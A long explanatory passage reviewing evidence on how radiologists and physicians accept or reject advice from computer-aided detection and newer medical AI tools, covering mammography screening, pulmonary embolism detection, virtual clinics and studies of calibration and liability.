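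Scoring each mark can help readers pick out the ones more likely to be true. If 70 percent of true marks and 10 percent of false marks got a high score, the 1,000 women would have 2.8 true marks and 200 false ones with high scores. About 1 in 72 high-scoring marks would then be true, compared with 1 in 500 of all marks. Showing marks only on spots the reader asks about reduces the burden further, because the reader never sees false marks on spots that didn't worry them.

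The interactive system can't help with a cancer the reader never noticed, because the reader has no reason to click there. That it helped suggests that many missed masses are errors of judgment, where the reader sees the spot and decides it is harmless. CAD's designers had built the prompts to prevent oversights. Hupse and colleagues both changed the timing and added the score, so their result doesn't show which change mattered. They also tested only masses. Hupse wrote that most radiologists already find CAD helpful for calcifications, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*.

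### What happened in screening clinics

Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared screening results with and without CAD, using 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 US sites between 1998 and 2002. After seven sites adopted CAD, their specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, as NEJM Clinician reported, and the share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 4.1 to 3.2 percent. Contemporary OB/GYN reported that biopsies rose by 19.7 percent while cancer detection stayed the same.

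Fenton and colleagues estimated that each additional cancer diagnosed because of CAD came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The laboratory rates above imply a similar number, 165 false alarms, but the agreement is partly luck because that figure assumes that 80 percent of missed cancers were marked. Nishikawa objected, also in Diagnostic Imaging, that only about 30,000 of the mammograms came from the CAD group, and that the curve behind the finding of lower overall accuracy looked wrong. *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011) covered a larger sample of 1.6 million film mammograms and again found lower specificity with CAD. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar, according to *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011).

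Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, pooled ten studies that compared a single reader with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). CAD increased recalls but not, as far as they could tell, cancer detection. When two people read each mammogram and a further step settled their disagreements, detection rose and recalls fell.

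Lehman and colleagues studied by far the largest set of digital mammograms, 625,625, which 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Cancer registries identified 3,159 cancers within a year of screening.

| Source | Comparison | Cancer detection with CAD | Recalls or false alarms with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues (2007) | 43 sites, 7 of which adopted CAD | Unchanged | Specificity 87.2%, down from 90.2% |
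| Taylor and Potts (2008) | 10 studies | Odds ratio between 0.96 and 1.13 | Odds ratio of recall between 1.09 and 1.12 |
| Lehman and colleagues (2015) | 495,818 mammograms with CAD, 129,807 without | 4.1 per 1,000 women in both groups | Recall rate 8.7%, against 9.1% without CAD |

Sensitivity in Lehman and colleagues' study was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change this result. CAD was associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000), which fits the software's strength on calcifications. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was lower with it, at 83.3 against 89.6 percent. Lehman and colleagues advise caution with this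 result, which comes from a subgroup. They also couldn't rule out that radiologists had used CAD more often for difficult cases.

Not all the evidence on computer-aided detection (CAD) was negative. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial that randomly assigned 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that performance was comparable. Although that is a different comparison, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the CAD marks were worthless.

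### Why good marks changed detection so little

A tool can mark 80 percent of cancers and still find hardly any new ones, because radiologists already find most of the cancers it marks. The gain shrinks further because the tool misses some of the cancers that radiologists overlook, and radiologists dismiss some of its correct marks. In Nishikawa's experiment, the average radiologist overlooked about 31 lesions. The software marked 13 of them, or about 42 percent, and the radiologist accepted 29 percent of those.

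If the same rates held in a clinic where radiologists find 4 of every 5 cancers unaided, the software would raise detection from 4.0 to 4.12 cancers per 1,000 women, a gain of 3 percent. If radiologists accepted every correct prompt, detection would rise to 4.42, a gain of about 10 percent. Lehman and colleagues' interval for the odds ratio of detection runs from 0.84 to 1.15, and the pooled interval from Taylor and Potts ends at 1.13, so both studies could have missed either gain. Finding no change in detection therefore doesn't show that radiologists dismissed the correct prompts.

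Nishikawa argued in a 2011 talk (AuntMinnie, 2011) that the detection rate is the wrong measure because CAD can at most find cancers earlier. If CAD finds a cancer this year that the radiologist would have found next year, this year's count goes up by one and next year's goes down by one. In a clinic that has used CAD for several years, the two effects roughly cancel. This is a fair objection to studies that count cancers, but it is weaker against those that measure sensitivity, because a missed cancer that becomes apparent within the year still counts as a miss.

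To count dismissed prompts, a study would need records of where the software put its marks, which spots the radiologist had noted before seeing them, and where the cancer appeared. Lehman and colleagues had the radiologist's final assessment and the registry's diagnosis, but not the marks. In the CAD group, 375 cancers appeared within a year of a mammogram that a radiologist had read as clear. The software may have marked some of these cancers and missed others, and the rest may not have been visible yet.

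Studies that record the radiologist's opinion before and after the radiologist sees the software's marks come closer to measuring dismissed prompts, but they usually count a cancer only if somebody recalled the woman. In one such study, cited in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists alone found 41 of 49 cancers and the software marked 40. With the software's help, they found the other 8, an increase of 19.5 percent. The 49 therefore seem to be only the cancers that the radiologists acted on, so they would not include a cancer whose prompt the radiologists dismissed.

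In another clinical study, DOTmed reports, radiologists found 43 of 48 cancers without CAD and two more with it, and dismissed one marked mass that later proved to be cancer. Three useful prompts are far too few to estimate how often radiologists dismiss them. Nishikawa suggested to Yeager that clinics review the mammograms of women whose cancers they had missed and check which ones the software had marked. He was "almost certain" they would find prompts that radiologists had ignored.

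## Do clinicians still override correct AI findings in routine care today?

Clinicians still reject many of the positive findings from current AI systems. In German breast screening, radiologists rejected about half of the alerts they saw. In a US hospital system, they rejected about one in six of the AI's reports of a blood clot in the lung. It is much harder to find out whether the rejected findings were correct, because a patient whose finding the doctor dismisses usually doesn't get the test that would confirm it or rule it out. The laboratory tests of CAD avoided this problem because the researchers already knew which women had cancer.

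### An alert after the radiologist has called the mammogram normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study within Germany's screening programme. Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read mammograms from 461,818 women and chose whether to use the AI software. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, they and a head radiologist decide in a consensus conference whether to recall the woman.

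The software's "safety net" feature covers the roughly 1.5 percent of examinations that the AI rates most suspicious. The radiologist reads the images first. If the radiologist rates one of these examinations unsuspicious, the software shows an alert, marks the suspicious region and prompts a second look. Unlike CAD, the safety net interrupts only when its rating conflicts with the radiologist's.

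At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women.

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI score high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Breast cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 alerts, or 52 percent. They accepted another 536 that did not lead to a recall, so about three-quarters of the alerts resulted in no recall. Even so, about 1 alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with an estimated 1 useful mark in 2,500 for CAD. Among the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38 percent had cancer, compared with 14.5 percent of all the women recalled in the AI group.

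Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". That may be an overstatement, since a second radiologist read each examination and could have flagged some of them. Still, after adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was slightly lower with the software. At least one author is affiliated with Vara, which makes the software.

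Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a cancer. Radiologists dismissed about 219 cancers if cancer was as common among these alerts as among the accepted ones (19 percent), and about 22 if it was a tenth as common. The true rate is probably well below 19 percent, because radiologists had looked at the marked region before rejecting the alert. Eisemann and colleagues plan to use two to three years of follow-up to investigate whether the rejections were correct decisions or missed opportunities.

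The acceptance rate also covers only radiologists who were using the software at the time. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. In the group read without the software, 3,140 examinations scored high enough for an alert, but radiologists could not see the alerts. Any cancers missed there were therefore not cases of discounting AI advice.

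### What consensus meetings did with findings from the AI alone

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial used AI as a third reader. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, it covered nearly 55,000 women between April 2021 and June 2022. The AI and one radiologist together found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with slightly fewer recalls. A follow-up analysis studied the consensus meetings, where radiologists discussed each flagged examination and decided whether to recall the woman.

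Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports the recall rates and the share of recalled women who had cancer. Multiplying the two gives the cancers found per 1,000 flagged examinations.

| Who flagged the examination | Recalled after the meeting | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
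| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

The meetings recalled women a third as often when only the AI had flagged them, even though these examinations yielded twice as many cancers. Radiology Business takes this as a sign that radiologists trust the AI less than they trust each other. That is a natural reading, but the figures would be the same if the meetings had made no mistakes. Suppose 1,000 examinations flagged only by the AI include 10 cancers that are easy to confirm on a second look and 990 harmless spots, most of which radiologists can recognize as harmless. The meeting recalls 46 women, finds all 10 cancers and correctly dismisses the other 954 examinations. If those 954 had included 10 more cancers, the meeting would have missed half the cancers, but the recall rate and the yield would be identical, because neither depends on whether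 the women sent home had cancer.

To show that clinicians at the meetings held the AI to a stricter standard, a study would have to vary the stated source of the advice, as Gaube and colleagues did, or find out how many of the women dismissed at the meetings later developed cancer.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) shows how a lack of follow-up can make screening look perfect. Among 15,356 women, the software alone sent 861 extra examinations to the consensus meeting, which recalled 149 of these women and found 10 cancers. The study reports a sensitivity of 100 percent for two radiologists plus the AI, with 115 of 115 cancers found. But, as in some of the CAD studies, it counts only cancers that somebody acted on, so it would leave out any that the meeting overlooked among the other 712 women.

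### Five years of decisions about blood clots

The working paper *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) compares an AI's output with radiologists' reports at a large US academic health system. The AI looks for pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lungs, on CT scans that doctors ordered because they suspected one. The health system's hospitals began using the AI between 2019 and 2022, and the data run to August 2024.

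Radiologists agreed with the AI 97 percent of the time when it reported no clot and 84 percent of the time when it reported one. The 16 percent of clot findings they rejected may all have been false alarms. For example, if 100 of 1,000 scans show a clot, and the AI detects 88 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 clear scans, it flags 106 scans, about the same share as in the study. Of those flags, 17 percent are wrong, and a radiologist who never made a mistake would reject them all.

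Radiologists rejected about 30 percent of the AI's clot findings in the first year and about 12 percent by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. If the AI's findings were equally reliable throughout, radiologists either rejected some real clots at first or later accepted some false ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes, begun to defer to the AI too much, or worried about liability for a missed clot. The mix of hospitals and radiologists also changed during the study.

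After five years, radiologists still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's clot findings and the median radiologist rejecting none. Some of this variation is chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month. That works out to about seven AI clot findings a year, so one rejection changes that person's rate by 14 percentage points.

Unlike PRAIM, this study has some follow-up on dismissed findings, from patients who had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that radiologists rejected the AI's clot finding on the first scans of about 500 patients, but only 26 of these patients had a second scan in that time. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 17 of the 26 and that there was one in 8.

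We can't conclude from these 8 patients that 31 percent of the rejections were mistakes. A clot on the second scan may have formed after the first scan, and a clot on the first may have dissolved before the second. Patients who come back for another scan probably still have symptoms, so they are more likely to have a clot than patients who don't come back. Death rates were roughly the same before and after the hospitals introduced the AI, but that comparison is too crude to detect the effect of a few missed clots.

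### Virtual clinics, where doctors may not have seen the advice

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) covers 461 video visits to an urgent-care clinic that the Cedars-Sinai health system runs with the company K Health. Before each visit, an AI asked the patient about 25 questions in a chat, then used the answers and the medical record to suggest diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The physician could read these suggestions before deciding.

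The AI's suggestions and the physician's decisions matched in 57 percent of visits. Expert physicians then graded all the visits where the two differed and a sample of those where they matched.

| Experts' rating | AI's initial recommendations | Physicians' final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI's recommendations were rated better in 20.8 percent of visits and the physician's decisions in 11.3 percent. Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's suggestions, and the study did not record who did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the senior authors, called this the study's "major uncertainty", ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care* reports. The 20.8 percent may therefore include visits in which the physician never saw the AI's better advice.

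If no physician scrolled down, the study compares the AI with unassisted physicians. If all of them did, assisted physicians scored below the AI alone, as in the NOHARM study. Presumably only some did, so the 20.8 percent can't be read as a rate of underreliance.

The physicians also had information that the AI lacked. Some patients changed their story between the chat and the video call, and some conditions, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye, were visible on camera. The experts judged that physicians handled such cases better. The AI did better at ordering appropriate tests and following guidelines. Its largest advantage was in urinary symptoms, where its advice was rated higher in 40.8 percent of visits and the physicians' in 9.2 percent.

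The experts could tell which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the grading. The AI gave no advice in 133 other visits because its confidence was too low, so the comparison leaves out cases where it might have done worse. Nobody followed up the patients, so a decision that the experts called potentially harmful may not have hurt anyone.

*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger series of 102,059 virtual primary-care visits. The clinician's final diagnosis was on the AI's list in 84.2 percent of visits and was the AI's first choice in 60.9 percent. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Clinicians could see the list before deciding, so some may have taken their diagnosis from it, and a visit counted as a match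 even if the clinician followed a wrong suggestion. In the other 16 percent of visits, about 16,000, the clinician chose a diagnosis that wasn't on the list, but agreement figures can't show which of the two was right.

### A certified assistant that saved time

Doctors can also use all of an AI's advice and gain no accuracy if the AI isn't very good at the task. The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based assistant with a CE mark, which allows its sale in the European Union. The results came out in September 2026 as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three written cases of rare inflammatory diseases.

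| | With Prof. Valmed | With usual resources | Prof. Valmed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 49.2% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds | – |

Physicians in both groups first answered unaided. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), accuracy then rose from 23.3 to 35.0 percent among those using their usual resources and from 22.2 to 33.3 percent among those using the AI assistant Prof. Valmed. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. The assistant helped about as much as the usual resources did, in less than half the time.

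In an analysis they call exploratory, the researchers found substantial overreliance and little underreliance. This makes sense because the AI put the right diagnosis first only a third of the time, so physicians had far more chances to accept wrong advice than to ignore correct advice. Their average confidence rose from 39 to 57 percent with the assistant, well above their accuracy. Because the cases came from published reports with known diagnoses, the researchers could tell which rejected suggestions were right, which none of the live studies can do reliably.

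### Why dismissed findings are so hard to check

Researchers running live studies can check doctors' decisions much more easily when the doctor suspects disease and the AI doesn't. In PRAIM, radiologists sent 8,032 examinations to a consensus conference although the software had tagged them "normal". The conferences recalled 1,905 of these women for further tests, which found 20 cancers that the AI had missed. There is no comparable count of cancers that the AI caught and the radiologists dismissed, because those women didn't have the tests. The recorded disagreements therefore make the AI look worse than it is.

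PRAIM has most of the records that the older CAD studies lacked, but it still lacks outcomes for women whose alerts were rejected. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's AI on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 54.1 percent of the cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist. It also flagged 25 percent of the interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. The radiologists read these mammograms without seeing the AI's output, so they could not have overridden it. But similar follow-up in PRAIM would show how many women with a rejected alert later had cancer at the marked spot.

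It would be quicker to offer tests to a random sample of patients whose AI findings doctors had dismissed. If 5 percent of the rejected alerts in PRAIM pointed to a cancer, testing 200 of these women would find about 10 cancers. It would also mean calling back about 190 healthy women, most of whom radiologists had already cleared.

When researchers know the correct diagnoses in advance, they can easily check whether clinicians were right to reject the AI's advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a test on stored images, clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation in 104 of the 499 cases where they had first disagreed with it. Their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of the 104. The AI may also have been wrong in some of the other 71, so they can't all be counted as rejections of correct advice. Rejections in live care may go wrong at a different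 rate, because a clinician with a patient in the room has information that a stored image lacks.

Even complete follow-up wouldn't reveal every correct alert that radiologists rejected. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. If a radiologist rejects an alert on such a cancer and it never causes symptoms, the rejection will look correct, even though the AI was right that cancer was there. This could matter in PRAIM, because 61 of the 204 cancers found after accepted alerts were ductal carcinoma in situ, which doesn't always progress.

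## Is it a mistake for a doctor to discount accurate AI?

Follow-up can show whether an AI finding that a doctor rejected was correct, but not whether the doctor had a good reason to reject it. A reason is good if relying on it would lead to good decisions across many patients, and some common reasons meet that standard much better than others.

### Three radiology departments and their AI tools

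Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital for ten months from January 2019, watching them make more than 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments each had an AI tool that gave an answer without reasons. In published research, each tool had performed about as well as radiologists, so doctors who disagreed with a tool were not disagreeing with a clearly better reader.

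The radiologists made their own assessment before clicking to see the AI's. In all three departments the two assessments differed in most cases, but only the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| What radiologists read | CT scans in thin slices | Mammograms | One X-ray of the hand |
| What the AI showed | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes around suspected cancers | An age in years and months |
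| Response to a conflicting result | Investigated it, often changed their reading | Looked briefly, usually dismissed it | Reread the same X-ray, rarely changed |

One lung radiologist found that the AI had marked three spots he had not reported. He examined each on the scan, then accepted two and rejected one. Lung radiologists could look at a disputed spot in new ways by scrolling through neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing older scans.

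The breast radiologists each read over 100 patients a day, spending under three minutes on each case. One said of the AI's results, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

In the bone-age department, radiologists compare the X-ray with a textbook that has one standard image per year of age, while the AI gave answers such as 11 years 8 months. Some of the disagreement may just be rounding. If children's bone ages are spread evenly between the yearly standards, a radiologist who always picks the nearest one will differ from a perfectly precise tool by three months on average. But some gaps were larger. One radiologist estimated a child's bone age at 8 or 9 when the AI's estimate was nearly 10. She checked the same two sources again, found nothing new and kept her answer.

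Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists' use of the AI's advice depended on whether it reduced their uncertainty, how rushed they were, and how much other imaging they could consult. They studied only three departments, too few to separate these factors. They also lacked full follow-up of patients, so they don't know whether radiologists were right to dismiss the advice.

### Information the AI lacks

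Some of those dismissals had good reasons. One breast radiologist ignored a mark because earlier mammograms showed that the mass had been there for a couple of years. Suppose an AI that sees only the current image gives a spot an 80 percent chance of being cancer, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the spot has stayed unchanged for years, and that is ten times as common among harmless spots as among cancers, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, or a probability of 29 percent. A radiologist who settles on 29 percent is right to discount the AI's estimate so heavily.

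This reason applies only when the doctor knows something relevant that the AI doesn't, so it can't explain the laboratory results where both had the same information. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 and the physicians read the same written cases. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the radiologists had clinical histories that the AI didn't have, but these improved their accuracy by only 4 percent, and the radiologists gained nothing on average from the AI.

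### Doubt about whether the accuracy holds for these patients

An AI's published accuracy is measured on particular patients at particular hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUC was 0.63 and it caught 33 percent of sepsis cases. Only 12 percent of its alerts were right, so a clinician who doubted any given alert would usually have been correct.

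An AI can also be accurate at the wrong task. The same review describes an algorithm that used past health spending as a stand-in for illness when choosing patients for extra care. US health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm picked too few Black patients. It did what its developers had trained it to do, and the doctors who used it could not see the flaw.

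Doubt is therefore reasonable until a hospital has tested the AI on its own patients. Individual doctors can't do this test themselves, because they see one alert at a time and often don't learn the outcome. If the AI does well on that test, a doctor needs a more specific reason to discount it. Doubt doesn't always explain discounting, however. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study gave the AI little weight, even though only 16 percent of them thought it was inaccurate.

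### Missing a disease is worse than a false alarm

If a doctor thinks a missed disease is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, they should order more tests whenever the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + *k*). The typical radiologist in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had a *k* of about 2, which gives a threshold of about one in three. If *k* were 9, the threshold would be one in ten.

Suppose an AI reports "no disease" whenever it estimates the probability of disease to be below 50 percent, and its estimate for one patient is 30 percent. A doctor with *k* = 9 who accepts that estimate should still order the test. A study that compared the doctor's decision with the AI's label would count this as overriding the AI, even though the doctor accepted its estimate.

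A doctor who worries most about missing cancer is justified in keeping a suspicion when the AI finds nothing. One breast radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that she couldn't drop a biopsy just because the AI classified an area as normal. But the same worry should lead doctors to accept more of the AI's warnings. Radiologists instead rejected 71 percent of the useful CAD prompts in Nishikawa's experiment and about half of the alerts in the German screening study.

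The better defence of dismissing warnings is that checking them takes time. If a radiologist spends five seconds on each CAD mark, and about 1 mark in 2,500 is useful, each useful mark takes about three and a half hours to find, enough time to read about 70 mammograms at three minutes each. In the German study, about 1 alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, so at five seconds per alert, each cancer would take less than a minute to find. Time pressure is therefore a good reason to ignore CAD marks but a poor one to ignore the alerts in the German study.

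### Liability and answering for a diagnosis

The law doesn't clearly favour ignoring AI. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice, and according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI is not yet customary in medicine, so failing to use it is not yet negligent. But a doctor who receives an AI recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong one, or for disregarding available information if they reject a right one.

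Doctors may still see more danger in following the AI. The review cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service, has received its first claims that name AI use as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, has received referrals about doctors misusing AI. These claims and referrals don't establish fault. They may also miss harm from rejected advice, since a patient may never learn that a doctor overruled a correct AI. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason beyond the fact that the system produced it.

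Doctors also have to defend their decisions to patients and to one another. A lung radiologist asked Lebovitz and colleagues how anyone could trust the machine that much when "you're still responsible". A bone-age radiologist imagined being asked how she knew that a child's bone age was 11 years 8 months and having no answer. Gondocs and Dorfler (2024), in *AI in medical diagnosis*, interviewed 17 dermatologists and also identified responsibility and explainability as two of their four themes. These interviews show what worries doctors, but not how often the worry changes a diagnosis or whether colleagues think less of a doctor who follows an AI.

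Even if the worry is justified, keeping an answer that is easier to defend but less likely to be right can make sense for the doctor's career and still be a mistake for the patient.

### Overrating one's own accuracy

The doctor in the invented example from the first section was right in 74 percent of cases, and the AI in 90 percent. Suppose the doctor knows the AI's accuracy but believes their own is 95 percent. If the doctor's and the AI's errors were unrelated, the doctor would expect to be right in 68 percent of the cases where only one of them was right. The doctor was actually right in 60 of 280 such cases, or 21 percent. Rejecting most of the AI's advice makes sense given what this doctor believes, but the doctor is mistaken about their own accuracy.

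Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, argue that the gain from AI depends on ability, beliefs and calibration. Ability is how often a person is right unaided. Beliefs are the probabilities they report. Calibration here means how closely a person's average confidence matches their accuracy, so a well-calibrated person who is 75 percent confident on average is right 75 percent of the time. Overconfident people will override a very accurate AI when they should defer, and underconfident people will defer to a poor one even when they know better.

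The researchers tested this with 732 people online, who judged whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. One randomly chosen group saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs. Participants knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. The researchers measured each participant's ability and calibration on photographs the participant judged without AI help.

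Caplin and colleagues found that people with low ability gained more from the AI. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated, meaning better at judging their own accuracy, gained 20 percent more. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained most. The researchers also estimated that if everyone had judged their own accuracy correctly, the AI would have narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much as it did.

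In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin, one of Caplin's coauthors, looked for the same pattern in the public data from Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists. He used all 227 radiologists and the 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction. He counted a radiologist as right about a finding if their probability and the expert panel's average fell on the same side of 50 percent. Confidence was the probability the radiologist gave to their own answer, so a report of 10 percent for a fracture counted as 90 percent confidence that there was none. Two radiologists who are both right 90 percent of the time, but whose confidence averages 91 and 97 percent, would have calibration gaps of 1 and 7 points.

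A radiologist who read a scan carelessly without the AI would look both less able and more helped by the AI. To avoid this, Martin measured each radiologist's ability and calibration on all their patients except the one whose gain he was calculating.

By this yes-or-no measure, accuracy rose from 90.1 to 90.6 percent with the AI. The table shows how many percentage points larger or smaller the gain was for radiologists one standard deviation higher on each trait.

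| What the analysis included | Higher unassisted accuracy | Better calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.34 (p = 0.052) | – |
| Calibration only | – | −0.01 (p = 0.96) |
| Both | −0.69 (p = 0.005) | +0.49 (p = 0.026) |

Calibration alone did not predict how much radiologists gained from the AI, probably because the better calibrated ones also tended to be more accurate. They had fewer errors for the AI to correct, which offset the benefit of their calibration. When Martin compared radiologists of similar accuracy, the better calibrated ones gained more, as in the online experiment.

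The result weakly supports Caplin and colleagues' argument. Half a point is about one more correct answer in 200. The calibration result was clear only among the 35 radiologists in the before-and-after design, where a second look may explain some of the gain. It was not statistically significant in either of the other two designs taken alone, or when Martin measured calibration in two other ways. He had not registered the analysis in advance. His measure also compares averages, so a radiologist who is overconfident about lungs and equally underconfident about bones would count as perfectly calibrated. The findings are associations, so they don't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

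### How physicians reason when the AI disagrees

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, asked physicians to think aloud while deciding whether patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The main group was 47 medical students and first-year doctors. Each diagnosed one patient from a CT image alone, then two more with lung measurements and a recommendation from an AI that the researchers said was 90 percent accurate. The researchers had actually written the recommendations themselves, one right and one wrong for each participant.

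| Recommendation | First impression right | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36 of 47 (77%) |
| Right | 34 of 42 (81%) | 38 of 42 (90%) |
| Wrong | 36 of 44 (82%) | 24 of 44 (55%) |

At least 12 of the 36 participants who started with the right answer gave it up after wrong advice. Of the 8 who started with the wrong answer and got correct advice, at least 4 changed their answer. These counts are approximate because the researchers inferred first impressions from what participants said aloud when the recommendation was already on the screen.

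Jussupow and colleagues estimated that participants would have been right 87 percent of the time if the AI had been right in 90 percent of cases, as they had been told. That is better than the 77 percent they scored alone, but worse than the 90 percent they would have scored by always following the AI.

In the recordings, participants settled conflicts with the AI in two ways. Some relied on beliefs about themselves ("I'm not an expert") or about the machine. One said it would be stupid not to believe the system, "since it has learned it". Others checked whether the lung measurements and the image fitted the recommendation. Jussupow and colleagues found that wrong diagnoses often came from relying on beliefs or from looking at the data too quickly. A doctor who rejects an AI's answer out of confidence in their own skill makes the same mistake as one who accepts it because computers are clever,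 since neither has checked whether the answer fits the patient.

Looking at the image and measurements was unusually useful in this study because the researchers had chosen clear-cut cases, where both always pointed to the right diagnosis. In a real conflict, the evidence may support both sides.

### Can a doctor reasonably reject an answer because it comes without reasons?

*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let doctors see how an AI reached its recommendation, so that they can decide whether to change their judgment and can improve their practice. The head of AI research at the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues studied thought instead that a good record was enough and that no explanation was necessary.

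In the invented example, a doctor who couldn't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones did best by accepting them all. Being unable to check an AI's answers is therefore a poor reason to discount them if the AI has proved more accurate than the doctor on the same kind of patient. Caution makes sense when nobody knows how accurate the AI is, because a doctor who also can't check its answers has no way to judge them.

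Doctors usually have more information than the doctor in this example. They know which of their own answers are guesses, and they can rely on the AI more in those cases. The example also counts only today's cases, so it leaves out what a doctor might learn from seeing the AI's reasons.

### Is checking the bottleneck?

*Augmentation or erosion?* offers a hypothesis for why AI helps in some tasks and not in others. When an AI marks a region of an image, the doctor can check it quickly by looking there. When a chatbot gives a diagnosis in fluent prose, the doctor has to ask whether the findings fit that disease, whether they fit another one better, and whether the chatbot has left something out. That takes about as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. A doctor who doesn't have time for that must either trust the answer or ignore it.

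Colonoscopy fits the first half of this idea. Software flags possible polyps during the exam, and the doctor looks at them. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 54.8 percent of patients with the software and 40.4 percent without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1 and 20.3 percent. Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, where GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores, fits the second half. But the colonoscopy and diagnosis trials also differed in the task, the doctors and the accuracy of the AI, any of which could explain the contrast.

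The hypothesis should apply to wrong advice too. In an experiment described in the same review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. A category for a whole mammogram doesn't show the reader where to look. An AI that marks nothing is even harder to check, because the reader has to read the whole image to confirm that it is clear. Among ten British screening readers, median sensitivity to cancers that the AI had missed was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. Both experiments included far more AI errors than would occur in a clinic.

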